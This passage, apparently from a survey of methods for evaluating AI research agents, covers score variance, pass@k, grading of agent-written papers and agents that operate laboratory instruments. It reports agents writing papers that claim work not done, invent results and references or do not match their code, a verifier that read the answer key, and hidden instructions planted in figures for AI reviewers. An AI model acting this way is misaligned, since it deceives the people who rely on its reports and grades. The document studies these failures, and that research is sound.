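In the classifier example, grading adds no variation, because the same classifier gives the same answers on the same 10,000 photographs. Suppose that scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 points when one submitted script is used to retrain the classifier repeatedly, and 0.8 points across whole runs. Because variances add up, rather than standard deviations, randomness in training accounts for 0.2² / 0.8², or about 6 percent of the variance. The rest comes from the agent writing different code in each run.

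Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, express this as a formula:

variance of a score = τ² + σ²

Here σ² is the variance between repeated evaluations of the same product, and τ² is the variance in true quality between the products of separate runs. To estimate them, the tester makes several runs and evaluates each product *M* times. The variance among each product's scores, averaged over the products, estimates σ². The variance between the products' average scores, minus σ² / *M*, estimates τ². The subtraction removes the evaluation noise left in each average.

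Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this on scientific software in *Accelerate Bench*. Agents have eight hours to speed up each of 32 programs, such as simulations of molecules or airflow. The score is the share of running time saved, or zero if the program's output is wrong. The team saved the submissions from three rounds of runs by two agents and graded each one twice more without rerunning the agents.

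| | GPT-6 Astra | Hy4-Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions graded again | 96 | 77 |
| Standard deviation when regraded | 1.45 points | 1.57 points |
| Standard deviation between independent runs | 2.48 points | 4.42 points |
| Submissions whose correctness changed | 3 | 7 |

Running times typically varied by about 3 percent, but the changes in correctness were more surprising. Seven of the ten submissions had numerical errors close to the allowed tolerance, and the other three once failed to run. On many tasks the grader draws new hidden inputs each time, so a borderline program can pass one grading and fail the next.

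For GPT-6 Astra, measurement accounts for about a third of the variance in scores between runs, though with only three runs this estimate is very imprecise. If it is right, grading one run ten times would reduce the standard deviation of its score only from 2.5 to 2.1 points. Averaging three runs, each graded once, would reduce it to 1.4. Extra runs are therefore usually more useful than extra gradings.

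The balance may be different when the grader is a language model. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) cites a test that measured agreement between graders on 30 industrial maintenance scenarios, using a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.61 with a model as judge and between 0.74 and 0.82 among people. With a judge like that, a tester should grade at least a sample of the submissions several times.

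### Ten runs of the same software agent

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) shows how much scores from single runs can vary in software repair. The study used SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects. Automated tests grade each problem as solved or not. The study ran three models in two harnesses at two randomness settings, with ten runs of each of the twelve combinations on every problem, for a total of 60,000 runs.

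For each combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. A gain of two or three points reported from one run per task may therefore be due to chance.

Setting the temperature to 0 turns off the model's deliberate randomness, so it should always pick the most likely next token, but rounding errors and the way servers batch requests still cause small differences. The scores varied at least as much at temperature 0 as they did with the randomness on. One model's score also fell from 31.4 to 20.4 percent in one of the harnesses.

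Small differences between runs grow because everything the model writes affects what it writes next. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the first 93 tokens were identical. In one run, the agent then looked for the faulty code in a single file and inserted its fix in the wrong place. In the other, it searched the whole folder, read more of the code and solved the problem.

These results apply only partly to agents that run experiments. Averaging over 500 tasks greatly reduces the effect of luck, and few tests of research agents have even 100. With the same randomness per task, the study's median standard deviation of 1.5 points would grow to 5.9 points on 32 tasks and 15 points on five. The two agents tested on Accelerate Bench, which has 32 tasks, varied somewhat less (2.5 and 4.4 points), likely in part because its scoring gives partial credit. An agent that saves 40 percent of the running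 time instead of 50 loses only a little, whereas a software fix either passes or fails.

Experiments also add random variation from model training, and they often last longer. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer runs to vary more but did not test this. We can be fairly confident that single runs are unreliable for research agents too, but testers have to measure how much results vary on each benchmark.

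### How many runs to make

The number of runs needed depends on the standard deviation *s* of a single run's score and on the true difference *d* that the tester wants to detect. For an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 percent significance level, each agent needs about

*N* = 15.7 × *s*² / *d*²

runs over the whole set of tasks. With the median *s* of 1.5 points in the software study, a difference of two points takes 9 runs and a difference of one point takes 36. If two agents on Accelerate Bench both varied as much as Hy4-Preview, detecting a difference of three points would take 35 runs each. With 32 tasks and eight hours per task, that is up to 8,960 hours of work per agent. If both were as steady as GPT-6 Astra, 11 runs would be enough.

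Few papers repeat their runs enough times to reliably detect the gains they report. Zeng and colleagues collected 171 results from nine papers on systems that improve an agent's instructions or harness. The proposed system led its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. None of the results came with an estimate of variance, and only six were averaged over more than one run of the system. When Zeng and colleagues ran their own experiments, reliably detecting a 3.4-point lead took about 5 runs on the least noisy benchmark and 23 on the noisiest.

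### The chance that at least one run succeeds

When a run either succeeds or fails, many papers report pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced the standard way to estimate it. The tester makes *n* runs, of which *c* succeed, and asks how often a random choice of *k* of them would contain no success. There are C(*n*, *k*) ways to choose *k* runs from *n*, and C(*n* − *c*, *k*) of those choices contain only failures. Therefore

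pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

With 3 successes in 10 runs, pass@1 is 1 − 7/10, or 30 percent. There are 252 ways to choose five runs from the ten and 21 ways to choose five from the seven failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 91.7 percent.

A common shortcut is to put the observed success rate into 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, which gives 83.2 percent here. That would be right if the agent's true success rate were known to be exactly 30 percent, but when the tester has to estimate the rate, the result is too low on average. For an agent whose true rate is 30 percent, the shortcut averages 76.0 percent over many tests of ten runs each, while the formula by Chen and colleagues averages the correct 83.2 percent.

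The better formula still gives a noisy estimate with so few runs. With two successes instead of three, pass@5 falls from 91.7 to 77.8 percent. A tester who wants a precise pass@5 needs many more than five runs.

The best of several runs is the right figure to report when the user can tell which run succeeded. For example, if an agent is searching for a faster program or a proof that a computer can check, one success in five runs is still a discovery, even though the user paid for four failures.

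Pass@k is the wrong figure when nobody can tell which run succeeded. If the classifier agent correctly answers whether the new loss function helps in 3 of 10 runs, a user who runs it once will probably get a wrong answer. A user who runs it five times will probably get conflicting reports and not know which to believe. Chen and colleagues note that pass@k assumes an oracle picks the best attempt. Their best model solved 77.5 percent of programming problems when the hidden tests picked from 100 attempts. It solved 44.5 percent when the team picked the attempt to which the model gave the highest average probability per token, not much above the 37.7 percent from a single attempt. Models have improved greatly since then, but users still have to choose among attempts, as the repeated attempts on MLE-bench showed.

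To measure reliability, the tester can report pass^k, the probability that all *k* runs succeed. For *c* successes in *n* runs, this is C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*). With 3 successes in 10 runs, the chance that two runs both succeed is 3/45, or 6.7 percent. One agent in the software study had a pass@1 of 34.4 percent, a pass@5 of 52.9 percent and a pass^5 of 15.5 percent, which are all fair descriptions of the agent but suit different uses.

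### Averages, intervals and paired differences

To combine scores from many tasks, the tester first averages the runs within each task and then averages those task scores. Otherwise a task with ten runs would count twice as much as a task with five. In the invented scores below, each entry is an average over several runs.

| Task | Agent A | Agent B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 15 | +5 |
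| 2 | 45 | 41 | +4 |
| 3 | 62 | 60 | +2 |
| 4 | 89 | 80 | +9 |
| Average | 54 | 49 | +5 |

Because both agents did the same tasks, the tester can use the differences in the last column. They range from 2 to 9 points, and their average of five points has a standard error of 1.5 points. If the tester treated the two columns as unrelated samples, the standard error would be 20 points, and the lead would seem easily explained by chance. It would be that large because scores vary so much between tasks, with both agents scoring about 70 points more on task 4 than on task 1. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting this kind of paired difference whenever a paper compares models.

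The usual way to get an interval is the bootstrap. A program draws a new set of scores at random from the observed ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average. It does this thousands of times and reports the range containing the middle 95 percent of those averages.

An interval's meaning depends on whether the program resamples runs or tasks. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* holds the tasks fixed and resamples the runs, so its intervals show how much the result might change if someone repeated the test on the same tasks. Accelerate Bench resamples the tasks, so its intervals show how much the result depends on which tasks the benchmark contains. On that benchmark, Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 8.0 points, with an interval from 0.0 to 17.3. For 64 of the 120 pairs of agents, the interval for the difference excludes zero.

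Results on one set of tasks may be a poor guide to results on another. In a competition that Patel and colleagues describe, the correlation between teams' ranks on public and hidden tasks was 0.69 in the planning track. In the execution track it was −0.13, although with 13 teams that figure could be due to chance.

Two agents' scores can differ significantly even when their separate intervals overlap, so overlap alone does not establish a tie. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, the intervals for Malena and the Chain search rule overlap, but Malena's lead is significant because the interval for the difference between them, 1.0 to 8.4 points, excludes zero.

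### Gains that vanish on retest

An agent that keeps whichever version scores highest will also keep lucky versions. If the current version's true score is 50 percent but it scores 57 by luck, the next version has to beat 57 to replace it, which a lucky version is more likely to do. The recorded score can rise for hours while the true score stays the same.

Zeng and colleagues measured this in systems that improve an agent without retraining its backbone. In each round, a model rewrites the agent's instructions, the agent attempts 18 validation tasks once each, and the system uses the scores to decide whether to keep the change. Over 16 runs of two such systems, the average recorded gains grew to between 6.9 and 9.0 points. When the team retested every saved version eight times on the same 18 tasks, the gains were between −3.2 and +0.4 points. The recorded gains were therefore mostly luck.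 Fitting the instructions too closely to the tasks can't explain the drop, because the tasks had not changed.

A separate experiment with 100 candidate instructions found that some did help. Choosing the best one for each task would have raised the success rate by about 3.3 percentage points more than luck could explain. But comparing two candidates using one run each identified the better one only 49.7 percent of the time, which is no better than chance. Language models that read the logs were no more accurate.

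The experiments by Zeng and colleagues cover instructions and harness code, where every measurement requires new agent runs, but not systems that improve a program with a repeatable score. A research agent that measures each classifier on the same 10,000 photographs gets much less noisy scores. Noise becomes a problem again when the validation set is small or each measurement needs new training. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), a system chose among programs using 16 validation examples. On one dataset, the programs it chose scored 1.6 points lower than the starting program, although the validation scores implied a gain of 5 points.

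In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) built a harness to keep agents from getting worse during long searches, as earlier agents had tended to do. It splits the labelled data once, with 80 percent for training, 10 percent for guiding the search and 10 percent used only to choose the final submission. The agent sees its score on the search data but not the labels. With this harness, the agent's average percentile on 30 MLE-bench competitions rose from 81.5 after 24 hours to 83.1 after 72. The team concludes that noisy evaluation, not memorised data, had caused the earlier declines.

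The final score should always come from the held-out test data. If the agent trained the same method many times and kept the luckiest result, as in InnovationEval, the tester should also retrain the method with new seeds.

### A worked report

In this hypothetical test, two agents each attempt ten machine-learning tasks, with five runs per task. A run succeeds if its submission beats the published method on hidden test data.

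| Task | Agent A, successes in 5 runs | Agent B, successes in 5 runs | Difference in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | +20 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | +20 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | +40 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | +60 |
| 6 | 5 | 2 | +60 |
| 7 | 3 | 1 | +40 |
| 8 | 0 | 2 | −40 |
| 9 | 0 | 1 | −20 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | −20 |
| All | 33 of 50 (66%) | 25 of 50 (50%) | +16 |

A tester could truthfully publish any of these headlines:

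- **"Agent A beats agent B by 16 points."** This compares average success rates. With the tasks fixed and the runs redrawn, the interval is about 4 to 28 points, so A's lead on these ten tasks is significant.
- **"Agent B solves every task, while agent A fails on three."** This counts a task as solved if any of the five runs succeeded.
- **"No significant difference between the agents."** This asks about other tasks of the same kind. When the program redraws the tasks, the interval runs from about −4 to 36 points.

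A user who will run an agent only once on tasks like these should probably choose A. It also succeeded in all five runs on six tasks, while B did so on only one. A user who can run an agent five times and check the results may prefer B. But B succeeded only once on three of the ten tasks it solved, so the tester should retrain and retest those submissions before claiming that B solved them. Both intervals are also somewhat too narrow because there are so few runs and tasks.

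The report should give all of these results and lead with the one that fits the question the test set out to answer, which the tester should fix before seeing the data. Readers also need to know how the runs took place:

| Item | Entry in the invented report |
|---|---|
| Backbone | Exact model version for each agent, high reasoning effort for both |
| Harness | The same plain coding session, which asks the agent to continue if it stops early |
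| Hardware | One H100 GPU and 16 processor cores per run |
| Internet access | None, apart from a local copy of standard software packages |
| Budget allowed | 12 hours, including model responses, and $20 of model calls |
| Budget used, on average | A: 10 hours and $13. B: 7 hours and $8 |
| Debugging cap | None, but the harness stops a run after the same error five times in a row (three runs, all B) |
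| Baselines | Published methods, rerun on the same hardware. A 12-hour hyperparameter search beat them on tasks 1 and 2 |
| Failed runs | 103 started. Three stopped when a machine failed, and the tester replaced them. Seven ended without a valid submission (two by A, five by B) and count as failures |
| Cost per run, with GPU time at $2.50 an hour | A: $38. B: $25.50 |
| Selection rule | The submission with the best validation score, chosen by the agent |

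Agent B had a lower success rate than agent A but cost slightly less per success, about $51 compared with $58. It also left an average of five hours unused per run, even though the harness prompted it to continue.

A tester can raise any score by selectively replacing failed runs, so the rule for handling them needs particular care. Liu and colleagues replace a run only if the infrastructure or the connection to the model fails, and they use the new result whatever it is. Crashes, wrong outputs and timeouts that the agent caused count against the agent.

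In Liu and colleagues' evaluation, the provider's safety system stopped three of Claude Opus 5.5's 32 runs after wrongly flagging the work as dangerous biology or hacking. They published the model's score both with those runs counted as zero (59.4 percent) and with them left out (65.6 percent). The 6.2-point gap is larger than the standard deviation between repeated runs of either agent they tested three times.

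## Grading open-ended research that has no single metric

In the running example, the classifier agent had to find out whether a new loss function raises accuracy, and a program could check its result. Suppose the tester asks instead why the new function helps. The agent might guess that the function gives less weight to photographs with wrong labels. It then has to decide what evidence would test that guess, such as whether the gain disappears once the labels are corrected. If the gain remains, the agent has to drop the guess and look for a better one. The accuracy score would not show whether the agent did any of this well.

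When a task has a fixed metric, the tester has already chosen the question and the evidence, and the agent can see from its score when an approach is failing. TasteVal and InnovationEval leave more decisions to the agent, but they also produce a numerical score. When there is no such score, a grader has to read and judge the research, and different kinds of graders can reach very different verdicts on the same work.

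### Shadow evaluations

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two papers that were not yet public. The results were graded by researchers who wrote those papers and had spent months on the questions. The team calls this a shadow evaluation because the agent works on the same question as the original researchers without seeing their answer.

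Both papers were submitted to the NeurIPS 2026 conference. The Personas paper studies whether researchers can break a language model's personality down into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The TabPFN paper is about models that make predictions from tables of data. For that paper, the agent had to design an alarm that goes off, before anyone knows the right answers, when such a model becomes less accurate on new data.

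The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 in a general-purpose harness called OpenClaw. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model calls, separate GPU credits and full web access. It could start subagents and check its remaining time and money. It could also have its drafts reviewed by a subagent that saw only the finished paper, and by three outside AI tools. The six days include a 24-hour extension, which the team granted because the agents had submitted papers that fell short in their own reviews.

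The human graders used the conference's scales:

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, out of 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity, out of 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Significance, out of 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Originality, out of 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Overall, out of 6 | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |
| Grader's confidence, out of 5 | 4 | 5 |

The TabPFN agent tried several warning signals from inside the model, found that none worked well, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Nguyen had also found that these particular signals don't work, and objected only to the general claim. The Personas agent trained a model on text typical of a trait, such as formality, and measured the trait largely by counting typical words. David Africa, the other grader, pointed out that this measure may be circular.

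The agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments, with people stepping in only for logistics, such as a bug in OpenClaw. Both graders thought the agents' early hypotheses resembled their own first ideas. The trouble came afterwards, and Kirgis and colleagues identify five failure modes in the logs:

- The agents misjudged what a publishable result requires. They tested ideas on small, synthetic or hand-picked datasets and presented the failures as findings.
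- They did not respond creatively to criticism. In fifteen rounds of revision, the reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance, and the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims.
- They did not start again when an approach failed. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and never changed direction after that, although it had more than 100 hours left.
- They used their resources poorly. The Personas agent spent just over a third of its $3,000 and the TabPFN agent about 40 percent. One agent declared itself finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection from its reviewer.
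- They lost track of their instructions. The Personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Both papers ran over the nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review.

These failures overlap, since an agent that settles on an idea after five hours has little to spend its money on. Some of the study's coauthors attribute the failures to a lack of creativity, and others to poor reasoning or a fixation on early conclusions.

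The AI reviewers raised many of the same faults as the human graders, but listed them among so many minor ones that the agents gave them no priority. This is weak evidence that AI reviewers can recognise good research before agents can produce it, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well.

### Objections to the two case studies

Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate. An agent that writes an acceptable paper half the time would fail both times in a quarter of such tests, and leading conferences reject most papers written by people. The low grades are more informative than the rejections because they show that neither paper came close to acceptance. The logs also show similar mistakes in both runs. However, the questions came from ambitious conference papers, and agents may do better on routine questions.

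The graders knew that a machine had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. They are also coauthors of the evaluation, and one member of its core team co-wrote the TabPFN paper. This could have lowered the scores for significance and originality, which are subjective. It is less likely to explain the main criticisms, because anyone can check whether a paper exceeds the page limit or generalises from a handful of failed signals. An outside expert could grade the papers without knowing who wrote them, to show how much the graders' knowledge mattered.

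The harness could also be at fault. The OpenClaw bug forced 14 restarts in the TabPFN run and five in the Personas run, and the agent lost some of its accumulated context each time. To test this, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. This agent made the opposite budgeting mistake. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, leaving only a few hundred dollars of it for writing the paper. It did find a dataset with a real change in the data, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial changes. But its experiments were again too small, and the team saw no new contribution in the paper.

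The repeat makes it less likely that OpenClaw alone caused the failures, but it was a single run on one of the two questions, and it changed both the model and the harness. The original authors' published reviews cover only the Opus papers. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in AI research. Newer models have come out since, so the results describe agents from mid-2026.

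Some of the core team are known for thinking that AI is unlikely to improve itself into a runaway superintelligence soon, and they say so in the paper. That view could influence which questions they pick and how they read the logs. As a partial safeguard, the team surveyed twelve collaborators before showing them any results. Their median estimate of the chance of an acceptable paper was 30 percent. Nine of eleven expected an agent to get stuck on errors it couldn't resolve, which was too pessimistic. The survey shows that some findings were not foregone conclusions, but a better safeguard would be for people with the opposite view to choose the next papers and help read the logs.

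### Conditions written in advance

An expert can also state what would count as success before seeing any agent's work. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, to propose 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and list the conditions a good follow-up must meet. One follow-up is to find how much hardware noise a quantum-computing method can tolerate before its output fails. The agent gets the conditions along with the original paper, code and data, and has no time limit. A grading agent then reads the new paper, code and logs, and checks whether the work is honest, complete and good enough for the scientist.

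Nine agents wrote 135 papers, and none met all the conditions. The grader found integrity violations in 114 papers. Ninety did not match their code, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not done. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 11 of its 15 papers passing the integrity check.

The rule is strict because a paper fails if it misses a single item. GPT-6 Astra met 97.8 percent of the integrity items and 83.6 percent of the others. Some failures had more to do with paperwork than science, since 128 papers lacked required files or records, such as a dated plan. But 83 papers missed the scientific targets, so looser record-keeping rules would not have let most of them pass.

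To check the grader, Lee and colleagues had scientists read three of the papers on their own topic without knowing which agent wrote them. The grader agreed with all 41 of their judgments about whether a paper had met its goal. It did less well on broader scientific quality, where the conditions covered 75 percent of the scientists' criticisms and the grader agreed with 64 percent of those. Because this comparison counts only criticisms, it doesn't measure how often the grader would reject a good paper. The grader was also GPT-6 Astra, the model behind the best agent. When Claude Opus 5.5 graded a sample of papers four times each, it gave the same overall grade every time for 58 percent of them, compared with 87 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

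### Blind peer review

Blind review keeps graders from knowing which papers a machine wrote. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) used it to test The AI Scientist in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*. They gave the system the theme of a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and submitted three of the papers it wrote. The reviewers knew that some of the workshop's 43 papers came from an AI system, but not which ones.

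One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold, and the other two fell short. The organisers said they would probably have accepted the first paper, but the team withdrew it as planned. It reported a negative result, which suited a workshop about ideas that had not worked.

The workshop accepted 70 percent of submissions, while the main conference accepted 32 percent. Lu and colleagues judged that one of their papers was good enough for a workshop and none for the main conference. They picked the most promising outputs by hand at each stage, keeping those that fitted the theme, had working code and were correctly formatted. The one-in-three success rate therefore applies only to selected papers, and the rate for everything the system produced would probably be lower.

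This team did report its two rejections. A developer who publishes only acceptances can make a weak system look strong, because generating another paper costs little. If each paper has a 10 percent chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88 percent chance of at least one success. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, by contrast, reports failures as well as a success. Of the four research ideas its agents were tested on, three failed and one led to a paper at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI as the primary author.

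Peer review is also inconsistent for human papers. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that a second round of review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. One acceptance is therefore weak evidence of a paper's quality, and even weaker evidence of the quality of the system that wrote it. A developer who uses peer review to test a system should announce the number of submissions in advance and publish every decision.

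### Automated review of the paper alone

AI reviewers can grade hundreds of papers, but testers often use them without checking their grades against human judgments. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), for example, agents chose their own questions and wrote five papers. AI reviewers rated the papers as favourable or borderline for a workshop and gave them low scores for novelty, but nobody compared these ratings with human decisions.

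Lu and colleagues compared their automated reviewer with human reviewers. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of accepted papers a reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers it rejects. The automated reviewer scored 66 percent on conference papers from 2025, which were too recent to be in the model's training data. Human reviewers in the NeurIPS experiment also scored 66 percent, but the automated reviewer accepted 52 percent of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17 percent for humans. This is a serious weakness in a reviewer used to grade agents, because most of the papers agents write are poor.

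ResearchArena shows the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues had three agents each write three papers on each of 13 computer-science topics, 117 in all. They first graded the papers with the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which sees only the paper. It gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, slightly above the 5.42 for human submissions to ICLR 2025. But the reviewer barely separated the human papers that the conference had accepted, which averaged 5.59, from the rejected ones, which averaged 5.34. By the team's reading of its reviews, it would have accepted 76 percent of the accepted papers and 52 percent of the rejected ones.

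As with other model graders, these errors matter most when good work is rare. If 5 percent of an agent's papers deserve acceptance, only 7 percent of the papers the reviewer accepts will deserve it.

Authors can also manipulate AI reviewers. Torres (2026) reports in *No. 036* of the newsletter The Hallway Track that some published figures have contained hidden instructions to AI reviewers. A research agent graded by an AI reviewer could do the same, so this is another form of evaluation gaming to check for.

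### Review with code and logs

Zhang and colleagues then had all three agents review every paper with read-only access to its code and logs. Two members of the team also inspected each paper and its files.

| | Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | Codex with GPT-5.4 | Kimi Code with K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, paper alone | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Average score, with code and logs | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
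| Papers whose results or methods don't match the files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Papers with invented or incorrect references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Papers with too few or too small experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |

Access to the files nearly eliminated Claude Code's lead over Codex. Codex usually reported its modest experiments accurately. Kimi Code planned the most experiments and often invented the results. The team concludes that none of the 117 papers meets the standard of a leading venue.

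The drop in scores could have several causes, because the two rounds used different reviewers, instructions and evidence. No human papers went through the second round, and some of them would probably also lose points once a reviewer opened their code. The mismatches that people found by comparing papers with files are firmer evidence, and a reviewer who saw only the paper could not have found most of them. Both kinds of AI review also gave credit for honestly reported negative results where the team thought human reviewers would not.

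### A society of 936 studies

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a much larger November 2026 study by Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues, which gives a clearer picture of what running the code adds. For twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies, mostly on small language models, and reviewed one another's work. People supplied the hardware, budgets and topics but were not supposed to write code or edit papers.

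One laboratory founded a journal whose AI referees read only the text of each paper. The referees found the problem in 11 of 16 flawed drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those versions disclosed the limitation and the referees could not tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one.

Reading and running the code worked much better. During an outage, the journal's agent editor read the code of three submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. In one, the program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. A guest editor later turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the stored data. The criticized paper's main conclusion failed in 77 of 156 tests of major criticisms and in 24 of 120 tests of minor ones. The referees' ratings of major and minor were therefore only a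 rough guide, and the scripts were needed to find out which criticisms were right.

The agents were worse at interpreting results than at checking them. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68 percent treated this as proof that there was no effect, even though an experiment that is too small can miss a real one. The TabPFN agent made the same mistake.

The evidence on new ideas is less clear. Two Gemini models compared agent studies with 202 human preprints without knowing who wrote them. On a 10-point scale, they rated the agents' work 2.01 points higher for rigour and 0.39 points lower for novelty. But the models saw only text, and the study's own tests show that judging from text alone is unreliable. The agents' overall advantage also came entirely from one laboratory, which ran a structured replication programme.

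A comparison within one subject, continual learning, found a much larger gap in new ideas between 125 agent studies and 166 human papers from major conferences. Ninety percent of the human papers introduced something new, such as a method, benchmark or problem, compared with 20 percent of the agent studies. A fix that beat the strongest baseline appeared in 76 percent of the human papers and 11 percent of the agent studies. Selection explains some of this, because only the human papers had passed peer review. The agents' community also gave negative results as much credit as positive ones, so an agent had less reason to look for a fix. Even so, most of the agent studies stopped after diagnosing a problem in a test setting the agents had built themselves, much as the agents in the shadow evaluations gave up on their more ambitious aims.

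### Choosing a grader

The methods differ in cost by several orders of magnitude, and the cheapest ones measure the least.

| Grader | What a good result establishes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers who answered the same question | The agent made real progress on a hard, unpublished question | Up to $3,000 of model calls per question, GPU time and days of expert work |
| An automated grader with a scientist's conditions | The work is honest, complete and meets a bar set in advance | About 28 minutes of grading per paper, after a scientist has written and checked the conditions |
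| Blind peer reviewers | The paper can pass at that venue | Little for the developer, but hours of other people's time |
| An AI reviewer with code and logs | The reported results match the files | Model calls, and computing time if the reviewer reruns the analysis |
| An AI reviewer with the paper alone | The paper reads like a competent one | About 4 cents per review in the agents' journal |

Expert time is the scarcest of these resources. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) let groups of agents work on six areas of science and mathematics for a few weeks, and estimate that they would need months to review the output fully. A tester with many papers should therefore start with the automated check of code and logs and send experts only the papers that pass. Of the 135 papers in *Into the Unknown*, experts would then have had to read only 21.

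The experts should also read a random sample of the papers that failed. It would help even more to mix in a few anonymized human papers of known quality. If the graders reject those as well, their verdict is weak evidence about the quality of the agents' work.

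## Testing agents that must use laboratory instruments

When the classifier agent's script crashes, the agent loses some time, but the photographs are unchanged and it can try again. A program that controls a laboratory robot can use up a sample or bend a probe before it crashes. It can also do the wrong thing and finish without reporting an error.

Coscientist, an early chemistry agent described in *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight et al., 2023), used the wrong command name for the heater in a program for a liquid-handling robot. It looked up the right name in the manual, and the corrected program ran. In another experiment, at a remote-controlled laboratory, its code ran successfully, but the instrument injected an air bubble along with the sample. The agent's debugging loop could not fix this problem because no error message pointed to the bubble.

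### What changes when the experiment is physical

| Condition | Why retrying until the code runs fails | What to measure instead |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments are slow | There may be time for only two attempts | How well the agent chooses the next experiment |
| Equipment is costly | Each attempt keeps others from using it | Results per hour of instrument time |
| Actions can't be undone | The next attempt starts from a changed state | Whether the agent checks the state before acting again |
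| Instruments drift | The same code gives a different reading later | Use of calibration and control samples |
| Samples run out | Debugging uses up the material | Material used, and whether enough remains for repeats |
| Errors give no message | The code finishes and the reading looks normal | Share of faulty readings detected, and false alarms |
| Mistakes do damage | A retry can make the damage worse | Correct stops, safe refusals and needless ones |

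Suppose an agent has 2 millilitres of a purified protein, enough for ten measurements of 0.2 millilitres each. If it uses six to get its program working, it can't complete an experiment that measures two conditions and a control twice each, because that takes six and only four remain. A careful agent would debug the program with water. It would still need to make corrections, however. *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026) points out that laboratory automation rarely works in one attempt. A test should therefore allow corrections but count the material they use.

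Instrument drift can mislead an agent even when it repeats its measurements. If a detector's readings rise by 1 percent an hour, an agent that measures an old catalyst at nine o'clock and a new one at two will find the new one 5 percent better, even if the two are identical. Repeating the measurements in the same order gives the same false result. The agent could catch this by measuring a reference sample of known strength before and after each catalyst.

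Control samples can also expose a false discovery. The Chinese news report *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026) describes an agent from Google that designs molecules and tests them with a liquid-handling robot. In a screen involving the protein myoglobin, the agent appeared to have found a better molecule, but a control showed that the molecule did not recognise its target. The agent changed its design rules, and the next round went better.

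### Faulty readings, stopping and refusing

In *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) let agents operate a microscope that images single atoms by moving a metal tip across a surface. The agent had to get the tip into good condition but could only infer its shape from the images. In one run, it applied the same voltage pulse twice. The first pulse made the tip worse and the second sharpened it. An agent that repeats a command therefore has to take a new image each time to find out what the command did.

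In another run, the motor that moves the tip jammed, and nobody told the agent. It noticed that something was wrong but guessed that the tip had moved off the crystal onto the glue, so it ordered longer moves. Later it realised that it could not work out the tip's position from the number of steps it had ordered, but it still had not identified the jam when the operator told it and raised the motor's voltage. The agent then ordered another 6,000 steps, which moved the tip only about 6.5 nanometres. The run still ended with a tip that passed an expert's check, so a grader who looked only at the final image would have missed the jam and the agent's failure to diagnose it.

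Knowing about the jam from the start helped a stronger model but not a weaker one. Claude Opus 5 made four moves of 200 to 500 steps, checked the result of each, and succeeded. GPT-5.4-mini received the same prompt but soon ordered moves of 1,000 to 3,000 steps, and failed.

Testers can plant faults, such as a disabled motor, an empty reagent well or a blank in place of a sample, and measure how often the agent detects them. Some runs should have no fault, so that testers can also count false alarms.

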